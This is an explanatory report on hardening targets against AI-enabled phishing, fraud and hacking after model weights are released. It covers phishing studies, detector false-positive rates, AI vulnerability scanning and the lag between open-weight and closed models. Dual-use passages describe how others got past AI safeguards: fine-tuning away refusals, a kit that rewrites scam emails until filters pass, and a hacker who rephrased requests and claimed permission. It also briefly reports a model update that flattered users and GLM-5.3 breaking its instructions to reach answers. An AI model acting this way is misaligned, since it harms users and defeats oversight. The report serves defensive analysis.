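# Hardening the Targets of AI Misuse: Defences in Cybersecurity, Fraud and Influence Operations After Model Weights Are Released

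## What target hardening is and why released weights call for it

Target hardening means making the things attackers go after harder to harm. The term comes from crime prevention, where it covers locks, safes and window bars. Against the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), it means changing the software an attacker would break into, the payment a scammer needs and the platform a propagandist must use. Because it doesn't require changing the attacker's model, it is most relevant to open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model can monitor users and cut them off because they can reach the model only through the developer's service, but this control is lost when people can run the weights themselves.

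### One phishing email, from training to damage

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Spear phishing does the same with a message written for one particular person, which used to take the attacker time. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, automated this work and tested it on staff at a university with 7,741 employees. Starting with only an email address, their program searched the web for it and passed the text of the first five results to small open-weight models running on local hardware. A version of Llama extracted the information about the person, a version of DeepSeek-R1 condensed it into a profile, and Phi-4 chose a plausible sender and wrote the email. Producing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one graphics card and cost roughly $120, or three cents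 an email.

Of the recipients, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with 3.7% and 4.1% for two generic emails. Emails that a researcher wrote by hand had a click rate of 24.2%, but writing 100 of them took almost 12 hours. The gap between 10% and 4% probably overstates what personalisation adds, because a web search found nothing about most recipients of the generic emails. In small control groups of people with a public profile, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on a generic email. The absolute rates are probably low, because the university had trained its staff and told them that an exercise was coming. Human writers also don't always do better than automated systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 101 participants, in which fully automated emails and those written by human experts both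 had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for a control group.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from a model to the damage it causes into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In the phishing case, a company trains a model that writes fluent prose (development) and publishes the weights (diffusion). An attacker uses the model to target people in a staff directory (use). Someone clicks and enters a password, which gives the attacker access to an account (initial harm). The impact is what the attacker does next, such as copying research data or locking the servers for ransom.

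The developer can influence development and diffusion. It can leave material out of the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, release in stages or not release at all. Once the weights are public, its influence largely stops, and the remaining steps fall to the university. The university can remove needless personal detail from its web pages, which makes emails harder to tailor. It can filter mail and require a second proof of identity at login, so that a password alone is not enough. It can also give each account few rights and divide its network into isolated segments, so that a stolen account gives an attacker little access. Czybik and colleagues put most weight on technical controls like these, arguing that some recipients will always click.

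### What a developer gives up at release

When people use a closed model through the developer's own service, the developer can screen requests and answers, check who its customers are, ban accounts that produce phishing messages in bulk, and tighten a filter soon after someone bypasses it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes what happens to these controls after the weights are released. A filter that ships with the weights is trivial to switch off. Refusals are trained into the weights themselves, but users can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Thousands of text models have already had their safeguards removed this way. The developer can't monitor private copies or ban the people who run them, and an improved version reaches only those who choose to install it.

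Developers also lose the ability to withdraw a model once they release its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

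A few controls still work after release, but less well. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that this deters many casual users but not motivated ones. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that firms which run open models for paying customers know which models they are running and could cooperate with the developers. Neither control would have affected the phishing experiment, because the models ran locally.

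Leaving dangerous material out of the training data survives release better than other safeguards, because a little fine-tuning does not easily bring back what a model never learned. This approach suits biology better than cybersecurity, fraud or influence operations. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from the defensive skills that resemble it. Fraud and influence operations draw on ordinary writing skills that any useful model needs, such as writing a friendly email to a colleague. The same overlap between harmful and legitimate uses weakens monitoring of closed models. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a request to find flaws in a program may come from the program's owner, so the model's developer has to guess at the purpose.

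Some open-weight developers now plan for this loss of control. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, accept that if a model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to move to the surrounding ecosystem. They also make a society's resilience part of the test for release, so the same model can be acceptable to publish at one time or place and unacceptable at another, depending on how well its potential targets are defended.

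### Fixed safeguards and changeable targets

A safeguard inside released weights is fixed at release. An attacker can probe it on a private machine indefinitely, and nobody else sees the failed attempts. The owner of a target is better placed to defend it, because they can change a check after it fails, see many of the attempts it stops, and limit how many attempts anyone gets.

Limiting the number of attempts makes a large difference by itself. Suppose each new wording of a request has a 1% chance of slipping past a safeguard, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 300 wordings offline gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a check at the target locks the attacker out after five tries, the probability is about 5%. This advantage lasts only while new identities are hard or expensive to obtain, because an attacker who can keep opening accounts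 has unlimited tries.

Visibility helped less at first in the phishing study. The university's commercial mail filter flagged 1 of the 3,949 emails the researchers exposed it to. But the emails shared a small set of invented senders, and once somebody had noticed this, a rule on those names could have filtered them reliably. An attacker can change the names, and the owner then has to find the next pattern. Attackers can also try messages against some defences before sending them. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a kit that tests emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they pass.

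Other asymmetries favour the attacker. In software, the attacker needs only one vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not intend, while the defender has to deal with all of them. A patch, the change that removes a vulnerability, protects a machine only after someone installs it. Until then, attackers can still use an exploit, the code or procedure that turns the vulnerability into a working attack. Hardening one target may also simply send attackers to a weaker one, which criminologists call displacement. So the ability to change a target is useful only where the target has an owner who notices the problem and acts, and where attackers cannot easily switch to a poorly defended target.

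### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide interventions into two kinds, according to where they act on the causal chain. Capability-modifying interventions act on development and diffusion by changing which AI capabilities exist or who can access them. Adaptive interventions reduce the harm that follows once a model exists and has spread. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building flood defences. The argument for shifting effort towards adaptation is that as training gets cheaper, controlling models means controlling ever smaller developers, which becomes impractical and eventually undesirable. Restrictions on a model also affect its honest users, whereas a second login check affects whoever is trying to enter the account.

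Adaptation comes in three kinds, one for each of the later steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or costly to attempt. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded. The table's examples for cybersecurity and influence operations come from Bernardi and colleagues, and those for fraud come from a companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

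| | Cybersecurity | Fraud | Influence operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Visible enforcement of the law against scammers | Proof that a human being is opening the account |
| Defence | Finding and patching vulnerabilities first | Better spam filters | Records of where an image or video came from |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals | Compensation or insurance for victims | Open investigation and, in extreme cases, a rerun election |

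Target hardening is narrower than adaptation. It includes most of the defence row and the parts of avoidance and remedy that change the target itself, such as account checks and backup power. It excludes criminal law and compensation. A measure's category depends on which event counts as the initial harm. For example, a second login check is a remedy if the initial harm is the theft of a password, but a defence if it is entry to the account.

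A single scheme often has several targets to harden. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, scammers trick victims into sending the money themselves, often to a money mule, who receives stolen money in a bank account and passes it on. Defenders can try to stop the fraud at the message, the victim's bank or the mule's bank. Influence operations frequently rely on coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), in which groups of accounts work together while misleading others about who they are. Platforms can act on these accounts without judging whether any post is true.

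Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples of resilience measures as illustrations and make no claim about their merits. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most such measures are in an AI context, though some, such as procedures for responding to cyber incidents, are relatively mature.

### How much risk a release adds

How much hardening a released model calls for depends on how much danger it adds to what was there before. Kapoor and colleagues call this addition marginal risk: the extra risk that open models create compared with closed ones or with older technology such as web search. They estimate it in six steps:

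1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society can defend against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 3 and 5 keep an analyst from treating every new capability as new harm. If an existing defence stops an attack regardless of who prepared it, a model that prepares it faster changes little. Kapoor and colleagues gave spear phishing as an example, because mail filters screen for it whether a human or a machine wrote the text. The university's filter had only one hit, which is evidence against that example. But the model may not have created this gap, since Czybik and colleagues expect well-written human emails to be just as hard to detect. The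 model did reduce what an attacker spends on each target, from seven minutes of a skilled person's time to three cents.

The fifth step separates harms that look alike at the fourth. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders can run the same searches on their own code. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable and found defence hard. The tools run on a phone, the pictures travel through anonymous or encrypted channels, and the person shown owns nothing she could harden. The judgement on software flaws reflected conditions in 2024. It explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which now depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it.

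Bengio and colleagues point out that judging releases one at a time can miss how small increases in risk compound. If each of ten releases raises the existing risk by 5%, no single release looks alarming, but the total risk rises by 63%. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method also does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

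### Rare harms and false alarms

Many defences at the target are detectors, which sort dangerous code, payments or accounts from harmless ones. Harmless items usually outnumber the others by a wide margin, and this limits even an accurate detector. A harmless item that a check flags as harmful is a false positive. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful items that the check catches, and *f* the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Then:

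precision = (*b* × *t*) / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a program has 100,000 functions (self-contained blocks of code), of which 100 are flawed. A scanner catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are real flaws, is 100 out of 5,095, or about 2%. An engineer who spends half an hour on each flag would need about 2,500 hours to confirm the 100 flaws. Because the scanner already catches every flaw, the only way to improve it is to reduce false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision rises to about 50%.

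In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this use of Bayes' theorem to intrusion detection systems and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits them. A count cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) fits this conclusion. Staff at one security operations centre faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% correctly flagged activity that turned out to have an ordinary business explanation.

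A detector can have high overall accuracy even when most of the emails it flags are harmless. In a test on English emails in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o was right 89.9% of the time, but only 32.0% of the emails it flagged were phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 caught the same share of the phishing emails, 88.9%, but wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o. As a result, 66.7% of the emails it flagged were phishing. These figures imply that about one email in twenty in the test was phishing. If the share were one in a thousand, the same error rates would mean that less than 1% of the emails flagged by GPT-4o, and less than 4% of those flagged by Claude Sonnet 4, were phishing. Whether a defender can tolerate that depends on what happens to flagged emails. A warning banner on a harmless email takes up a few seconds of the reader's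 time, but the same detector would be unusable if the filter deleted every email it flagged.

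## Finding software flaws with the models attackers also have

The owner of a program can search it for flaws with the same models an attacker would use, and can start earlier. Kapoor and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the risk was low, but their estimate depended on defenders keeping that lead. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

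### From a codebase to a proposed fix

Finding software flaws with AI involves several tasks that make different demands on a model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an April 2026 essay by Stanislav Fort, separates scanning, detection, verification and patching. Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for this work. He wrote the essay in response to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic developed but withheld from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

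Scanning narrows a program's codebase, which can contain tens of thousands of source files, to a shortlist of places worth a closer look. Anthropic has Mythos Preview rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then starts with the highest-rated files. Alternatively, a cheap model can read every file without ranking them first.

Detection takes one piece of code, ideally with notes on where outside data enters it, and produces a suspected flaw with a location and an explanation. Verification then either confirms the flaw and rates its severity, or dismisses it. The most convincing check is to run the program. Anthropic's setup includes a tool that halts a program when it misuses memory, so a crash is evidence of a flaw independent of the model's reading of the code. But many flaws cause no crash. For example, a program can show one customer another customer's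 records while running normally, and recognizing this as a flaw requires knowing that the owner didn't intend it.

Patching starts with the confirmed flaw and the code around it and produces a proposed change. The change has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and the maintainers responsible for the code have to accept it.

Fort argues that much of this work doesn't need the strongest models. In scanning, a less intelligent model can compensate by covering more code, since one that costs a hundredth as much can scan a hundred times as much code for the same money. Almost any model can detect some well-known mistakes, but most models miss others. Small models do worst at verification, where they often confirm flaws that don't exist. There is less evidence on patching, but one small model that correctly analysed a difficult flaw also proposed essentially the same fix as the developers.

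Open-weight models are closest to the best closed models at finding vulnerabilities, which matters most for defence. They are furthest behind at building exploits, which attackers need and defenders can often skip. One example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

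### Small models on two showcase flaws

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it presented several flaws the model had found in widely used software. AISLE isolated the code containing two of these flaws and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model answered a single request without tools.

One flaw had been in FreeBSD, a free operating system, for 17 years. The code copied data from the network into a space of fixed size without checking that it fitted, a textbook mistake. All eight models found it, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text). The other flaw had been in OpenBSD, a related system, for 27 years. Spotting it takes careful reasoning about what happens when a counter passes its largest value and starts again. Fort graded the models' answers from A+ to F.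 Qwen3 32B correctly assessed the severity of the FreeBSD flaw but declared the OpenBSD code secure.

After publication, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the corrected FreeBSD code. AISLE then ran both versions through most of the models, usually three times each.

| Model | Runs that found the FreeBSD flaw | Runs that called the corrected code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
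|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | no repeat test | no repeat test | C+ |

The models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported one in 13 of the 19 runs on the corrected code. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their answers didn't indicate whether it was present. These false positives make the result of eight out of eight much less impressive. Fort acknowledges that the prompts probably pushed the models towards finding something, and concludes that the system around the model has to catch such errors.

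Critics of the test also objected that AISLE had already done the hardest part by isolating the relevant code. Some prompts included a hint, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a counter wraps around. Fort describes the scores as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, ran a less guided test. It asked several models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to find vulnerabilities in the files containing the two flaws, and gave them tools to use. None found either flaw, and most attempts failed even after the testers named the function to look at.

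### AISLE's whole-codebase scanner

AISLE replied to the objection by building a simple scanner, described in Fort's *System Over Model*, that has to work out for itself where to look. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. In a second request, the model uses the briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews each finding over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the codebase, and makes a final decision to keep or drop it. The scanner never runs the code.

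AISLE first tested the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs and raised no related alarm on the corrected file. GPT-OSS-20b found it in two of three runs and also raised no related alarm on the corrected file, although it had wrongly flagged the corrected code in every earlier run. Fewer false alarms and an occasional missed flaw are what one would expect from adding a review step, but the earlier and later tests also differ in other ways. The results count only alarms about this flaw, so the scanner may have raised other false alarms on the same file.

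AISLE then ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system), about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan used GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model in OpenAI's range, and took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE ranked them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants. Some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed a bug in the same part of the system as the showcase flaw, and the security team began investigating a memory error that was about 26 years old. All the scans and tests that weekend, including a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, cost less than $100 in model fees.

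This answers part of the objection, since a cheap model found real bugs without anyone telling it where to look. The scanner's accuracy is still unknown, because Fort doesn't report how many of the top 30 to 40 findings were real, and AISLE did not examine the hundreds below them in the same way. Fort also does not report that the scanner rediscovered the subtler OpenBSD flaw. He expects it would miss many of the flaws AISLE's full system has found, including most of a set of 15 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

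AISLE has a commercial interest in the outcome, because Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model, and AISLE sells such a system. Anthropic, which sells models, has the opposite interest. Outside these tests, though, third parties have validated more than 180 of AISLE's findings as CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

### What defenders found at scale

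Anthropic launched Project Glasswing together with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The project gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can repair important software before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

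Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

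Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which gives a better view of accuracy. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws. No comparable figures are available for the nearly 17,000 findings with lower ratings. Only 28% of the findings rated high or critical had been checked, and Anthropic says that verifying and fixing flaws now limits progress more than finding them does.

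A precision of 90.6% doesn't measure how many flaws a model misses, because nobody knows how many a real codebase contains. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, planted flaws in real open-source software so that misses could be counted. The seven finalists' systems combined language models with older testing methods and worked without human help. In the August 2025 final, they together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and fixed 43. Teams in the semifinal a year earlier had found 37%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that hadn't been planted, and the average task cost about $152. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have gone unnoticed for decades, so the 77% is best used to measure progress between the two rounds.

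Maintainers have to deal with whatever the tools report. Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, wrote that a bias towards speculative findings is reasonable in an exploratory tool but "a ruinous one for a triage queue", as CyberScoop reported in May 2026. Each speculative finding takes human attention to dismiss. Code in C and C++ produces more false positives because these older languages leave memory management to the programmer and allow kinds of error that newer languages prevent.

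Better models don't remove this burden entirely. In July 2026 a contributor to an open-source security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) wrote that invented bugs were becoming rarer, but that most of the real ones were not bugs an attacker would exploit in practice. The people able to judge such reports were already busy.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its parent company Microsoft tried to do more of the checking before contacting maintainers. Their pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports to six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Microsoft security model scanned the code, a GitHub team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out a solution for each, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手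 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). The manual checks took about two days per project, and by 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 5% of the raw findings became reports, which shows how much sorting can happen before a report reaches a volunteer. The percentage doesn't measure precision, because the discarded findings included duplicates of real flaws. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

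The number of flaws left to find also varies. According to curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in the program, which is widely used for transferring data. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more, and curl is among the most thoroughly checked open-source projects. It is also much smaller and simpler than a browser. The contrast with Firefox suggests that repeated searches can find nearly all the flaws that current models can detect in a modest codebase, while many remain to be found in a large one.

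### The capability lag as preparation time

Early access to a strong model helps defenders until attackers get a comparable one. If open-weight models match a closed model's skill six months after its release, defenders with access to the closed model have about six months to find and fix the flaws it makes easy to find. The capability lag can therefore be used to estimate how long defenders have to prepare.

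The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most like it and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks on particular skills, such as finding flaws and analysing finished programs. The tasks range in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

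GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On the range, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. V4-Pro did worse on the range than the Opus models and GLM-5.2, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

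AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. When a model gets stuck, it is also unclear whether it lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on well-defended networks. However, AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

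The most important caveat to the July estimate is that it compared open-weight models only with closed ones released up to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and nobody knew how long open-weight models would take to match them. Later in July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave a first indication in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts. On 41 exploit-building tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

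Open-weight models caught up with the spring models within months. In October, the research group Epoch AI combined results from several tests into one index of cyber skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on the index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI launched in October and published as open weights in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, though neither completed the hardest range.

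| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Models from January to September 2025 | Best closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, range | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
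| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months to launch, 5 to open weights |

These estimates don't show a clear trend since July, and AISI judges that the gap has stayed roughly the same. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Scores can also be misleading. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the testing firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 had reached some correct answers by breaking its instructions. The lag may be longer in cyber skill than across all capabilities, for which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

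Defenders can use only part of the lag, because they first need access to the closed model, and any flaws they find must then be patched. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the software's developer up to 90 days to fix it before publishing it. If the lag is four months, a flaw found on the first day could still be unpatched three-quarters of the way through.

### Early access or open access

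Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview depends on this lead. In May, Anthropic argued that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Releasing it to everyone would have let attackers and defenders start using it at the same time. Giving it first to the makers of widely used software protects many people who never use the model, because they install the repaired software.

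By June some commentators thought the argument no longer mattered. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, cites a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was not very skilled and gave vague instructions, leaving the model to work out the details. Uren argues that the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. The closed models' safeguards rarely stopped him. In more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got round these refusals by rewording the requests and insisting that he had permission. Uren concludes that governments should put their effort into securing systems, since they can't keep dangerous models away from criminals.

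The example is good evidence about ordinary break-ins, but Mythos Preview stood out for finding new flaws and building exploits for them. Uren notes that an open-weight model from January was worse at this, and the joint test of Kimi K3 a month later also found a wide gap in exploit-building. So in June, early access still gave defenders a capability that attackers could not download. His conclusion also fits well with early access, which is one way to secure systems before criminals have the same tools.

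The lead had largely gone by the autumn. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI's December result supports the broader point that open-weight models had caught up with the closed models of the spring. Glasswing's partners had a head start of roughly four to seven months from April, depending on whether it ended with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

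Early access also leaves most defenders out. Fort worries that if people believe flaw-finding depends on a restricted model, they will put off using the tools they already have. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models. Anthropic agrees that generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Not having Mythos Preview is therefore a minor obstacle for a small company that has never scanned its code.

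Open-weight models can also help such defenders, who can run them on their own machines without sending confidential code to anyone. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. It began by giving selected security partners early access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Developers of open-weight models can therefore give defenders a head start too, but it ends permanently once they publish the weights.

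It is hard to tell from vulnerability disclosures whether defenders used their time well, because a rise can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, that attackers are, or both. After a wave of critical disclosures in October, some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the wave as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had begun to materialise, but also saw the strain on security teams as the system working.

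### What favours the owner of the code

Defenders have some advantages that don't depend on having a better model. The owner of commercial software has its source code, while an attacker usually has only the finished program, which is harder to analyse. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview was especially good at finding flaws when it had the source code. This advantage doesn't exist for open-source software, and it may shrink for commercial software because models are improving at the skills AISI tests, which include working out how a finished program functions.

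Owners can also search code before they release it. AISLE's tool checks proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl before they become part of the software. A flaw removed at this stage never reaches users, so nobody has to install a patch. But this protects only new code. The flaws in FreeBSD and OpenBSD were decades old, so the owners of such systems also have to search all the code they have already released.

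Scanning software with the models attackers use shows its owner which flaws they are likely to find. Each of the six models that AISLE tried on the 26-year-old FreeBSD bug found it in at least two of three runs. If a model has a two-thirds chance of finding a flaw in each run, and the runs are independent, all three runs will miss it only about 4% of the time. An owner who scans first can therefore fix most of the flaws that an attacker with the same model would find. Different models miss different flaws, so it helps to use several. Owners also have to scan again when a better model appears, as Mozilla did with Mythos Preview, which found many flaws that Opus 4.6 had missed.

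Finally, an attacker has to break into each target, but a developer can repair a shared library once for everyone who installs the update. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on any device that hasn't yet installed the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed how quickly open-weight models can use that information. GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

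## Getting a known flaw fixed and the fix installed

People still do most of the work that follows once a model has found a flaw. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, report it privately to the software's maintainers and write a patch. The maintainers then have to release a new version, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

### One serious flaw in curl, from report to release

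On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic privately reported a memory error in curl, the data-transfer program. Tong had used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new AI tool for checking open-source code. The report came with a reproducer, a packaged test that anyone can run to see the flaw occur. The curl security team confirmed the flaw within hours, and Stenberg praises the report in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

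Rating the flaw took more judgement. A malicious server could trigger the error while curl was uploading a file to it, then run its own code on the user's machine. But the attack works only if the upload is about the right size and the server's data lands in the right place in memory, which differs between systems. The team expected most attempts to cause nothing worse than a crash, so it rated the flaw high, the second-highest of curl's four levels, instead of critical.

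The fix then had to wait for a release. The team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six but went no faster, because it wanted to follow its procedures and avoid rushed mistakes. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, as it stood before a change in October, the maintainers warned the distributors who package curl for other systems no more than seven days before a release. They made the corrected code public no more than 48 hours before it, which left time for final tests.

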